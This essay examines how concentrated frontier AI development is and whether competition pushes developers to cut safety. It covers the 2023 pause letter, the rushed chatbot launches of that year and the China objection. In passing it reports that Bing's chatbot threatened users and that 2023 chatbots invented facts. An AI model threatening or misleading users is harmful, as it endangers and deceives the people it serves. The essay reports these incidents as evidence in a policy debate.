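# Concentrated AI development and the risk of a race to deploy: the argument of 2023 and the evidence since

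## Who builds the most capable AI, and what a race to deploy is

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build nearly all the very best models, and a larger group of Chinese and American firms is some months behind. Many countries also have national AI programmes, such as Sweden's WASP, that use state or foundation money to build up research, skills, computing power or models.

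In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. They feared that competition among developers (the companies or state bodies that train frontier models) was making safety a lower priority. Others disputed this or disagreed that a pause was the right response. The argument has continued since, while the companies and their data centres have grown enormously. Much of the argument is about a "race", a word that people use for several different contests.

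### What training a frontier model takes

A developer trains a model by feeding it text, code or images while computers adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, until it predicts the data well. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes leading models trained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in runs of more than 100 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose these figures for several of their largest systems, so recent numbers are mostly outside estimates.

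Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity for all this, is the main expense. In 2017 researchers trained the original Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, for about $900. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated $78 million of compute and Google's Gemini Ultra $191 million, according to Stanford HAI. Such estimates depend on the method. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, found that pricing a run at cloud rental rates gives about twice the figure that counting energy and wear on hardware does. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses the second method and estimates that the cost of the most expensive run grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026 but remained in the hundreds of millions of dollars. According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive,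 Dario Amodei, had expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single run as early as 2024.

The cost of a single training run understates the cost of entry, however. Developers spend most of their research compute on experiments and on models that they never finish or publish. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports this pattern at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Developers also need compute to serve users, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for some 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing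 power grew even more, about seventeenfold, because the chips also improved.

Skilled people are scarce too. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds. When Meta set out to catch up in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages. He also delivered soup to some of them by hand, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

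A newcomer therefore needs billions of dollars, a place in the queue for chips (one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones) and recruits from a very small pool of talent, at about the same time. Universities were the first to drop out, and by 2024 the cost of training had "effectively excluded" them from building their own leading models, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*.

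### How concentrated development was in 2023, and is now

Concentration is the degree to which frontier development lies with few developers; its opposite is fragmentation. In 2023 it was already high. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which the organisation behind the letter published a week or so after it, described the request as addressed to "a very small pool of actors". Wider counts point the same way. Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, which it selects for technical advance, historical importance or citations, and Stanford HAI and its 2026 report sort the list by origin:

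| Notable models | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From industry | 51 | 87 |
| From academia | 15 | 1 |
| From industry and academia together | 21 | 5 |
| With authors in the United States | 61 | 50 |
| With authors in China | 15 | 30 |

Epoch AI chooses the models by hand and keeps adding old ones, so the two columns are only roughly comparable. But these practices are unlikely to explain the fall from fifteen academic models to one. Industry's share rose to more than nine tenths, while the American lead over China shrank from about four to one to less than two to one. In 2025, OpenAI produced 19 notable models, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

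"Notable" is a much wider category than "frontier", and fewer companies make the very best models. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, ranks models on an index that combines many tests. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi 祁 (2026) points out in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that every model in the index's top ten in December 2026 came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 62 each. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47.

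The leading group is slightly larger when measured by compute. Epoch AI's middle estimates for the end of 2025 are the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The ranges for the first two overlap so much that either may have been ahead. The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, but the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic is rising. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if the two held a fifth of the total and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would hold about four fifths within five years. Epoch AI doubts that the wider economy could sustain such growth for long.

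Most of the money for the buildings and chips comes from a few very large firms. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists their planned capital spending for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta, a total of $720–740 billion. Spending at this level strains even firms of this size. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year. These sums cover more than frontier models. Google rents about half of its AI compute to cloud customers or uses it to serve them, and Meta needs much of its own to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

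OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Anthropic has agreed to rent a whole data centre from its rival xAI. The companies at the frontier therefore depend on one another while competing, which a simple count of developers doesn't show.

China's position depends on the measure. Its leading firms mostly publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag behind closed models in days. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between the best open-weight and closed models from January 2026. *Hugging Face最新报告*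 (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news account of a survey by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, puts the lag at two to five months. It adds that most of the platform's most popular open models are Chinese, and that Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as closed ones in some uses.

The gap looks larger in index scores (47 against 65) than in time (three months), partly because Artificial Analysis revised its index in October to include harder software and science tasks and more unpublished test questions. Under the old tests, the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer because they are closer to the long independent work that customers now want from AI. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), capability is also spread more widely in China, where dozens of firms, including a food-delivery company, build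 competitive models, while the American frontier is largely a contest among three companies.

### Three races under one name

Ferguson sees two barely controlled AI races, one among about five companies ("perhaps just two—at most a dozen") and one between two superpowers. The race among companies combines two contests, because the companies want two separate things.

AI developers compete for customers. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and a rival that releases a good product late misses out on some of this spending. But a market has room for several sellers, and a company that loses customers may win them back later or undercut the leader on price. Z.ai, for example, lists GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5.

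Some of the same companies also want to be the first to reach a particular capability, above all artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task), because the first to arrive might stay ahead. Qi suggests that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors, may be helping American companies to pull away again. If so, a developer could gain a great deal from a model that it never sold. The short delays that Raschka measured are evidence that leads have not lasted so far, at least among published models.

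Finally, states compete for power, and for them AI is a means to military and economic strength. The White House speaks of a national strategy for "global AI dominance". But the United States and China may not be pursuing the same goal. Gul describes American attempts to build general intelligence and a Chinese preference for spreading practical uses through the economy.

People who write about "the AI race" often confuse one contest with another, and so propose remedies that don't fit. If the United States adopted a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every developer at once, it could cover all American companies and so ease their rivalry for customers and for first place, but it would not change the rivalry between states. An agreement between the United States and China might also reduce the pressure on companies, as Ferguson hopes, but they would still compete for each other's customers.

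### Training, internal use and release

"Deploy" is also ambiguous. After training a model, a developer may use it inside the company, for instance to write code or run experiments, and may later release it to the public, either as a paid online service or by publishing the parameters. Weeks or months can pass between these steps, and some models are never released to the public. Stanford HAI classifies models that only the developer or chosen partners can use as "unreleased". Raschka warns that companies may have reached their scores earlier with private models, so a ranking of public models can understate how far ahead a leader is.

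A race to deploy is competition in which each developer gains by releasing a system publicly or using it internally before its rivals do. A rule aimed at one step can miss the others. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have applied to training models larger than GPT-4, but not to systems already on the market. According to Ferguson, an order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks some companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary government review 30 days before public release. A company could comply and still use the model internally during those 30 days.

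### How a race can lower safety

Suppose two minibus firms serve the same road, and passengers board whichever bus reaches the stop first. A firm that speeds while its rival drives carefully takes £50 a day in fares from the rival. Speeding also causes an average of £60 a day in accident damage, of which £20 falls on the firm and £40 on pedestrians. Speeding leaves a firm £30 a day better off than driving carefully would, whether it is taking £50 in fares from a careful rival or avoiding the loss of £50 to a speeding one. So both firms speed. The fares divide as before, and each firm is £20 a day worse off than if both had driven carefully.

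That is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety effort because others do, until all have less safety than they would choose together. The pedestrians' £40 is a hazard externality, the part of the danger from a competitor's speed that falls on others and that the competitor therefore ignores. A merger would solve only the first problem. Nobody would need to race for the stop, but the single firm would still have a reason to speed whenever the time saved was worth more than £20 to it. A speed limit that the police enforce deals with both problems.

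An AI developer that releases a badly tested model is in a similar position. It suffers some of the harm from an accident, through lost customers and lawsuits, and the public suffers the rest. Having few rivals could either reduce or increase the competitive pressure to take that risk. Three companies can watch one another and reach an agreement more easily than thirty could, and a company with a large share of the market has more to lose from a disaster that discredits the whole industry. On the other hand, three companies within three points of each other on the same index each have a real prospect of coming first, and any of them might lose the lead by delaying a month for testing.

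## The 2023 argument that competition makes developers cut safety

The people who asked for a pause in March 2023 had just watched several companies rush chatbots to market. They argued that rivalry was making these companies careless, and would still do so when the systems were far more dangerous. Four years earlier, three researchers at OpenAI had described how this could happen, and by 2023 executives were saying openly that they were in a race.

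### From ChatGPT to GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and gained more than a million users in five days. Meta had released a similar chatbot, BlenderBot, three months earlier, but it drew little interest. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, said BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe". Meta had set it to change the subject if a user asked about religion, for example.

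Pressure to move faster then grew inside Meta and Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), which draws on interviews with six of their current and former employees. Meta's staff circulated memos asking for quicker approval of AI products. Google declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" that would shorten its review of possible harms. Google had been slow partly because a chatbot's single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and because the company might be liable for a harmful answer. The industry had also been wary since 2016, when users provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into making racist remarks. One Google employee thought that OpenAI could get away with more because it had "fewer sins to pay for". Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, said that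 people in the field had expected China to push American companies, but that start-ups were doing it instead.

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. "A race starts today," said its chief executive, Satya Nadella. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) quote him in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* and add that the chatbot had threatened to harm users within weeks. Mollman (2023) reported that the speed of the launch surprised Google. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, about six weeks after Microsoft's launch.

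Some Google and Microsoft employees had objected to their companies' chatbots. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*, a blog post, reproduces part of an April 2023 New York Times investigation that relied on internal documents and 15 current and former employees. Two Google reviewers tried to stop Bard because they believed it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. Ten months earlier, ethicists and others at Microsoft had warned that a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. In a March 2023 email seen by the newspaper, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment "about things that can be fixed later". He believed that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run because it started first, and that the difference is sometimes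 "measured in weeks". The companies replied that they had limited the first release of their chatbots and had built filters against hate speech and obviously harmful content. By the end of March, Microsoft and Amazon had also cut their AI ethics teams (Bove, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, 2023).

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company kept the model's size, training data and methods secret, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". It also listed racing among the dangers of the release, because a race could lower safety standards and bring more advanced AI sooner. This concern was one reason it had spent months on safety work before the launch. OpenAI also hired expert forecasters to predict how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect the race. They thought that waiting another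 six months would slow the race, but OpenAI did not wait.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, followed about a week later. The institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others.

The signatories asked "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They said developers were "locked in an out-of-control race" to build and deploy systems that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They also quoted OpenAI's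 statement that "at some point" it might be important to have independent reviews before training and to limit the growth of compute, and replied, "That point is now."

During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, with independent auditing, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is a very high standard to reach in six months, the minimum length proposed for the pause. The signatories also wanted governments to set up new regulators, track large pools of compute, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research. The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute later suggested a threshold based on the amount of computation used in a training run.

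By 5 May the institute counted 27,565 signatures. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives more than 50,000 for about the same time. The counts may differ because the institute had to check names after pranksters added false ones. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 signatories (Fortune, 2023). The institute's list of prominent signatories also includes three research scientists at Google's DeepMind and the head of Stability AI, which made image generators. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are not on the list.

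### Why the organisers thought nobody would stop alone

The organisers at the Future of Life Institute wrote that they believed developers "themselves would like a pause" but might feel competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve this pressure. They based this belief on remarks in which the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had acknowledged risks and called for regulation, though none of these leaders had said they would stop if the others did. The institute cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. However, most of those biologists worked in universities and had no customers to lose. The institute also addressed the worry that other countries would catch up during a pause, replying that six months was too short for that.

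Struckman and Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to 143 early signatories of the letter, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". They shared a wish to slow AI development, and several blamed competition for its pace. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers thought a pause unlikely, partly because companies did not trust one another to observe it. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner hoped that the letter would give "some cover to companies for being cautious". The responses show that signing often meant less than full agreement with the letter, but the sample was small and included only signatories, so it cannot show what AI experts in general believed.

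In May, Bengio called the companies' competition "unhealthy" and said it was becoming "a vicious circle" (Fortune, 2023). Later that month Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) contrasted this statement with the pause letter. The statement was a single sentence and committed nobody to any particular action, so a company could sign it without losing ground to its rivals.

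No pause followed. In September, the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the institute, told Albergotti in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023) that he had never expected an immediate one. His main aim had been to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down. He compared the companies to drivers speeding through thick fog towards a cliff because "there's a lot of money right off the edge". Many of them, he said, hoped that reaching the edge would give them enough power to turn round and stop everyone behind them. If he was right, companies that wanted to prevent a dangerous race had a reason to try to win it.

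Tegmark wanted the government to force all companies to pause, and he wanted an agency for AI like the US Food and Drug Administration, according to an interview that AIPressRoom reposted. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI developer Inflection, told Axios for *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* that the organisers had been "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers whose help they needed.

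### How one company's haste spreads to the rest

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the reasoning behind this argument most carefully. Hadfield later signed the pause letter. In the paper's account, testing takes money and time, and a careful company may have to accept a less capable product or give up a profitable one. A company certain to be first will still test as long as it expects better sales or fewer lawsuits to outweigh the expense. In a race, every month of testing also reduces its chance of coming first, so it will test less.

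The result is a race to the bottom like that of the two minibus firms, but it can go through many rounds. If one of two evenly matched developers cuts its safety testing from six months to four, the other can catch up by doing the same, and then either can cut again. Askell and colleagues argue that this can continue until the race is barely worth winning. A company might even build a system it would prefer nobody built, because it expects a rival's version to be worse.

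Companies face the same temptation to cut safety when the race has no finish line and each is always trying to stay slightly ahead of the others. The temptation is strongest when the gaps between them are small. Such contests don't always harm the public. In a price war, companies also push one another into an outcome they would all like to avoid, but customers benefit. A race to cut safety is different because outsiders suffer part of the harm. Askell and colleagues therefore want companies to cooperate on safety while they continue to compete in research and products.

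The argument depends on an advantage from being first, which its proponents acknowledge may be weak or absent. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and studies of other industries suggest that they often do better. Events since 2023 also give some reason to doubt the advantage. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine before Google did, yet by December 2026 Google was one of the three companies that made all the top models and Microsoft was not. Schillace was therefore probably wrong about the importance of a few weeks. But a mistaken belief in a large first-mover advantage may be enough to start the race, because executives who hold it will still hurry.

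Askell and colleagues name five conditions that help companies hold back together: they trust one another, gain a lot if all cooperate, lose a lot if none do, lose little if a rival cheats, and gain little by cheating. These conditions explain the design of the 2023 proposal. A company would risk much less by stopping if every major developer stopped at the same time and each could verify that the others had. The institute could ask for verification but could not provide it.

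### Customers, courts and regulators

Drug companies also profit from being early, but they do not generally race to sell untested medicines. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers penalize drug companies for unsafe products. Together, these forces set a minimum level of safety that competition cannot lower. They expected all three forces to be weaker for AI, and the events of 2023 mostly support that expectation.

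Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it, and few people can judge the safety of a complex model. The early evidence was mixed. Users preferred ChatGPT to Meta's more guarded BlenderBot. But Meta withdrew another of its systems, Galactica, after three days of criticism of its inaccurate summaries of research. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after Bard made a factual error in a demonstration, according to *Chatbots Got Big—and Their Ethical Red Flags Got Bigger* (2023). Google still released Bard the following month. Critics and investors could evidently punish a visible, embarrassing mistake, but hidden flaws are harder to punish, and punishment for an irreversible accident would come too late.

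Fear of lawsuits helped slow Google before ChatGPT, but it was not enough to hold Bard back afterward. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can pay damages only up to what it owns, so liability gives it little reason to care about the difference between a very large disaster and an even larger one. Many harms from AI, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are also too diffuse to trace to one company. Tegmark wanted clearer liability law because companies could learn caution from lesser accidents, but he accepted that it would be useless against extinction.

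Regulation did slow companies down where it existed. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and China required companies to obtain approval for chatbots. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios that China's requirement proved governments can delay releases if they choose. The United States, which had most of the frontier developers, had the weakest rules, consisting only of voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with the companies. Aguirre called these "not nearly up to the task". Askell and colleagues had warned that good regulation would be hard to write because officials would need detailed technical knowledge and companies could move abroad.

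### Lessons from cars, aircraft and chemicals

Hendrycks and his co-authors published their account in June 2023, when the pause was already unlikely. They accept that competition can give customers better products, but argue that it also makes companies favour short-term profit over long-term risk. They cite three industrial disasters. Under pressure from imports in the 1960s, Ford planned to develop the Pinto in only 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed an updated aircraft to market to keep up with Airbus, with too little testing and pilot training, and 346 people died in two crashes. In 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas and killed thousands of people after its owner had cut spending on maintenance and staff training.

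These cases show that competitive pressure can contribute to fatal mistakes even where companies face lawsuits. A jury found Ford liable only after people had burned to death. The cases are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose them for their bad outcomes. Air travel, by contrast, became far safer over decades of fierce competition under strict regulation. Bhopal is also a poor match for a race to deploy, because the plant's owner was cutting costs as profits fell and had no new product to rush out.

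Their more ambitious claim is that competition selects among companies as nature selects among animals, and that good intentions "do not stand a chance". They argue that careful developers fall behind and lose influence, leaving an industry made up of those that hurry. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit organisation and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 because it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which then became convinced that it had to sell products too. These two histories support the weaker conclusion that a developer at the frontier needs a great deal of money, and that having to earn or raise it brings the developer into the race. They don't show that such a developer ends up no more careful than its rivals.

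Hendrycks and colleagues use a hypothetical case to extend the argument to states. A military leader who expects a 99 percent chance of losing a war without some AI system might accept a 10 percent chance that the system destroys humanity. If both sides reason this way, both build such a system, and everyone bears the risk without either side gaining an advantage.

### What people knew in 2023 and what they inferred

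By the summer of 2023 there was good evidence that ChatGPT had made Microsoft and Google hurry. Employees had described the rush to reporters, an executive had put it in writing, and Google had begun shortening its reviews. The claim that competition had made AI more dangerous was an inference that depended on several further assumptions.

One assumption behind the argument was that Google had earlier moved slowly for the sake of safety. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her, doubted this. In an article published by The Philadelphia Inquirer, she said that Google had lacked a business reason to risk its reputation, and that internal critics had never had much power. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," she said. On her account, Google's commercial caution had happened to protect the public, and competition removed it.

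It was also uncertain whether a later release would have been safer. OpenAI and others held that once developers have dealt with the predictable harms, they can discover the rest only through public use. The chatbots of 2023 made threats and invented facts, but these harms were much less serious than the "loss of control of our civilization" that the signatories feared. Nobody could observe what Microsoft and Google would have released if they had not been competing.

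The largest step in the argument was from chatbots to systems that could kill everyone, including their makers. A company willing to release a chatbot that might make false statements might still refuse to take that risk. The pessimists answered that it would not recognise the danger in time, or would expect a rival to go ahead anyway. The evidence of 2023 could not settle this, but one case counted against the pessimists. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable one. This did not prevent the race that ChatGPT began, but it showed that a developer could wait and stay in business.

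### Why leaders who fear the danger continue

In the extinction statement, the people best placed to slow down had publicly acknowledged the danger, which made their behaviour puzzling. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had signed the pause letter, tries to explain it in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He compares Altman to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike Altman, the driver asks his passengers first. Russell was still making a similar comparison, to Russian roulette, in February 2026, as Bove reported in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (2026).

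Häggström rules out ignorance of the risk as an explanation, because Altman had described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and Amodei had put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. Häggström offers four other explanations and thinks all of them contribute, but he warns that guesses about other people's psychology can easily be unfair.

Leaders may believe that if they do not build the technology, somebody else will. The evidence given for this is a 2019 remark by Altman that "technology happens because it is possible". It is rather weak evidence, since Altman was making a general point about technology and did not mention rivals.

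They may also believe that humanity will be safer if their own company builds advanced AI first. The history supports this reason more strongly. The founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and those of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group responded to a developer it considered unsafe by starting another, so fears about how the race was being run brought more competitors into it.

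A third possibility is overconfidence, a "macho" company culture in which people assume they will work out how to control AI in time. The last is short-term commercial pressure, which outside experts also emphasise. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected firms to release models even when they knew internally that severe harm was probable.

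Häggström insists that an explanation is not an excuse, and he doubts that appeals to the companies will be enough without strict regulation. How much regulation could achieve depends on which of his explanations matters most. A common rule that slowed every developer would remove the excuse that somebody else will build the technology anyway, and cautious developers would lose less ground to competitors. But a company that overrated its ability to control its systems would take the same risks even without competitors, unless the rule also let somebody outside the company decide when a system was safe enough.

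## The 2023 objection that a pause would help China

When the pause letter appeared, many of its American critics replied that China would carry on. Castro, in *The Sky Is Not Falling*, urged the United States and its allies to keep advancing AI instead of stopping and "allowing China to gain an advantage". He directed the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank backed by Cisco, eBay and Google, according to ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’*. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in early April that a pause would "simply benefit China", as Prakash reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause* (2023). In May the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, said that "potential adversaries overseas" would not stop, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023).

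The China objection is that if American or Western developers slow down, China will catch up or take the lead. People used it to make several claims, and a person can accept one and reject the rest. Some expected Chinese developers to close the gap during the pause, and some thought no agreement could bind China. Others argued that a Chinese lead would do more harm than the accidents a pause might prevent, or that the United States would lose its influence over the rules for AI.

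### Whether China would catch up

Mike Rounds, the leading Republican in the Senate's AI caucus, feared that a pause could leave the United States at a "six months to a year disadvantage", according to Fox News' *Musk’s push to halt AI development makes no sense*. Another Republican, then-senator JD Vance, said he was inclined to agree with the people urging caution, because they knew the industry best. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate hearing in May that one danger of regulation was that it might slow American companies while China moved faster, but he still asked for an agency to license the most capable systems (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*).

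The Future of Life Institute had replied that six months was too short for China to catch up, but it gave no figures. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023) provided better evidence that June. Chinese researchers told Toner, Xiao and Ding that China's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Baidu had presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, using only prerecorded examples, and early users found that it struggled with basic mathematics. WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model from 2021, had attracted attention for having ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined several models, which inflated the count. Toner, Xiao and Ding also found 17 Chinese models that used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three that used Chinese chips.

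If the gap was two years, a six-month pause would have left the United States 18 months ahead even if Chinese developers had continued at full speed. They might well have slowed down too. Toner and her co-authors compared them to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, because they relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting foreign research. Rounds's "disadvantage" would therefore have been a shorter American lead. The estimate of two or three years came from conversations, not measurements, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of four or more for a six-month pause to close the gap. The institute's reply was a good one in 2023, but it would be a poor one now because the measured lag was only about three months by December 2026.

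The Future of Life Institute also pointed out that a pause would cover only the largest training runs. Some critics attacked a much broader proposal. In R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole described a call to "freeze deployment and research", and warned of delays to stroke detection and cheaper energy. Most of that work could have continued under the pause. At a Senate hearing on military AI in April, Rounds turned from the pause to the armed drones of the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, which had nothing to do with models larger than GPT-4. But the pause's narrow scope doesn't fully answer him, because he was worried about the lead in the most capable models, which American developers would have stopped training.

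A lead is also worth less if a rival can steal the models behind it. Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, opposed a pause at the April hearing, but he told senators that the strongest argument for one was that American developers needed time to improve their cybersecurity so that adversaries could not take their models. According to the transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2023), he thought that dangerous cyber weapons and bioweapons would most likely come from models stolen from the United States or that relied on its chips. On that view, an American developer that hurries ahead with weak security may be helping China.

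### Whether China would stop, and whether anyone could check

Fortune's round-up of objections, *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023), quotes the technology investor Daniel Petre as saying there was "no way" China or Russia would stop if the American companies did. Matheny told Rounds that an international pause would be very difficult to negotiate in a verifiable form, and called this "close to impossible". Sherman suggested that a global halt was virtually impossible, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023). Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat, noted that no body existed to enforce one, as CBS News reported in *Father of ChatGPT*.

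Orrell, Thierer and Meserole cited the Soviet Union as a precedent, because it ignored a treaty against biological weapons during the Cold War and raced ahead with its programme. That treaty, signed in 1972, provided for no inspectors, so the case shows that a government may cheat when the stakes are high and nobody inspects its laboratories. It is less informative about an agreement with inspections. A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, which should be harder to hide than a laboratory. The signatories had asked for a "verifiable" pause without explaining how to verify it. Matheny offered part of an answer at the same hearing. He wanted companies to report large computing clusters and training runs, and he called for research into controls inside chips that would prevent anyone from training large models without safeguards. He proposed these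 measures to protect American security, but inspectors of an international pause would need similar tools.

Some people in China did support the letter. On 13 April, *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published an opinion piece by Gong (2023), *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity*. Gong thought the letter was imperfect but its spirit was "correct", and called for more attention to laws on AI "before it's too late". A state newspaper is unlikely to print a view that officials find unacceptable, but an opinion piece doesn't commit the government to anything, and Gong didn't name any Chinese developer that should stop.

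*Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*, which Communications Today reposted from the South China Morning Post, describes several Chinese supporters. Cai Hengjin, a professor at Wuhan University, said people had expected decades to prepare for AI that could outsmart them and now had "a couple of years". Zhang Yizhe of Nanjing University of Science and Technology disagreed with parts of the letter but signed because he wanted large companies to coordinate their work on language models. Alfonso Ngan of the University of Hong Kong, who also signed, was concerned about student assessment, and his university planned to ask students not to use ChatGPT for a semester. These supporters were academics and heads of small companies who could not have halted a training run at Baidu or Alibaba. Their signatures are evidence that Chinese experts shared the worry, but very weak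 evidence that China would have joined a pause.

### What Beijing required of chatbots in 2023

Four days after Prakash reported Schmidt's comments, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. Meyer (2023), in *China’s strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots*, used the rules to answer Schmidt directly, since China was now placing limits on itself. Under the draft, companies would have to submit a system for an official security assessment before offering it to the public. Its output would have to reflect "the core values of socialism" and contain nothing that might subvert state power. The regulator also asked for non-discriminatory training data and respect for intellectual property. Shares in Baidu, Alibaba and SenseTime fell that day.

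China already had some of the world's most detailed rules on AI. Toner and her co-authors describe regulations in force since January 2023 that required providers of online AI services to "dispel rumors" spread with their products. The April draft went further and would have made developers verify that both their training data and their models' output were true, which would be hard to do for text collected from the whole internet. Chinese companies were also struggling with censorship. One chief executive joked to Xiao that Chinese language models could not count to ten, because eight and nine together might suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

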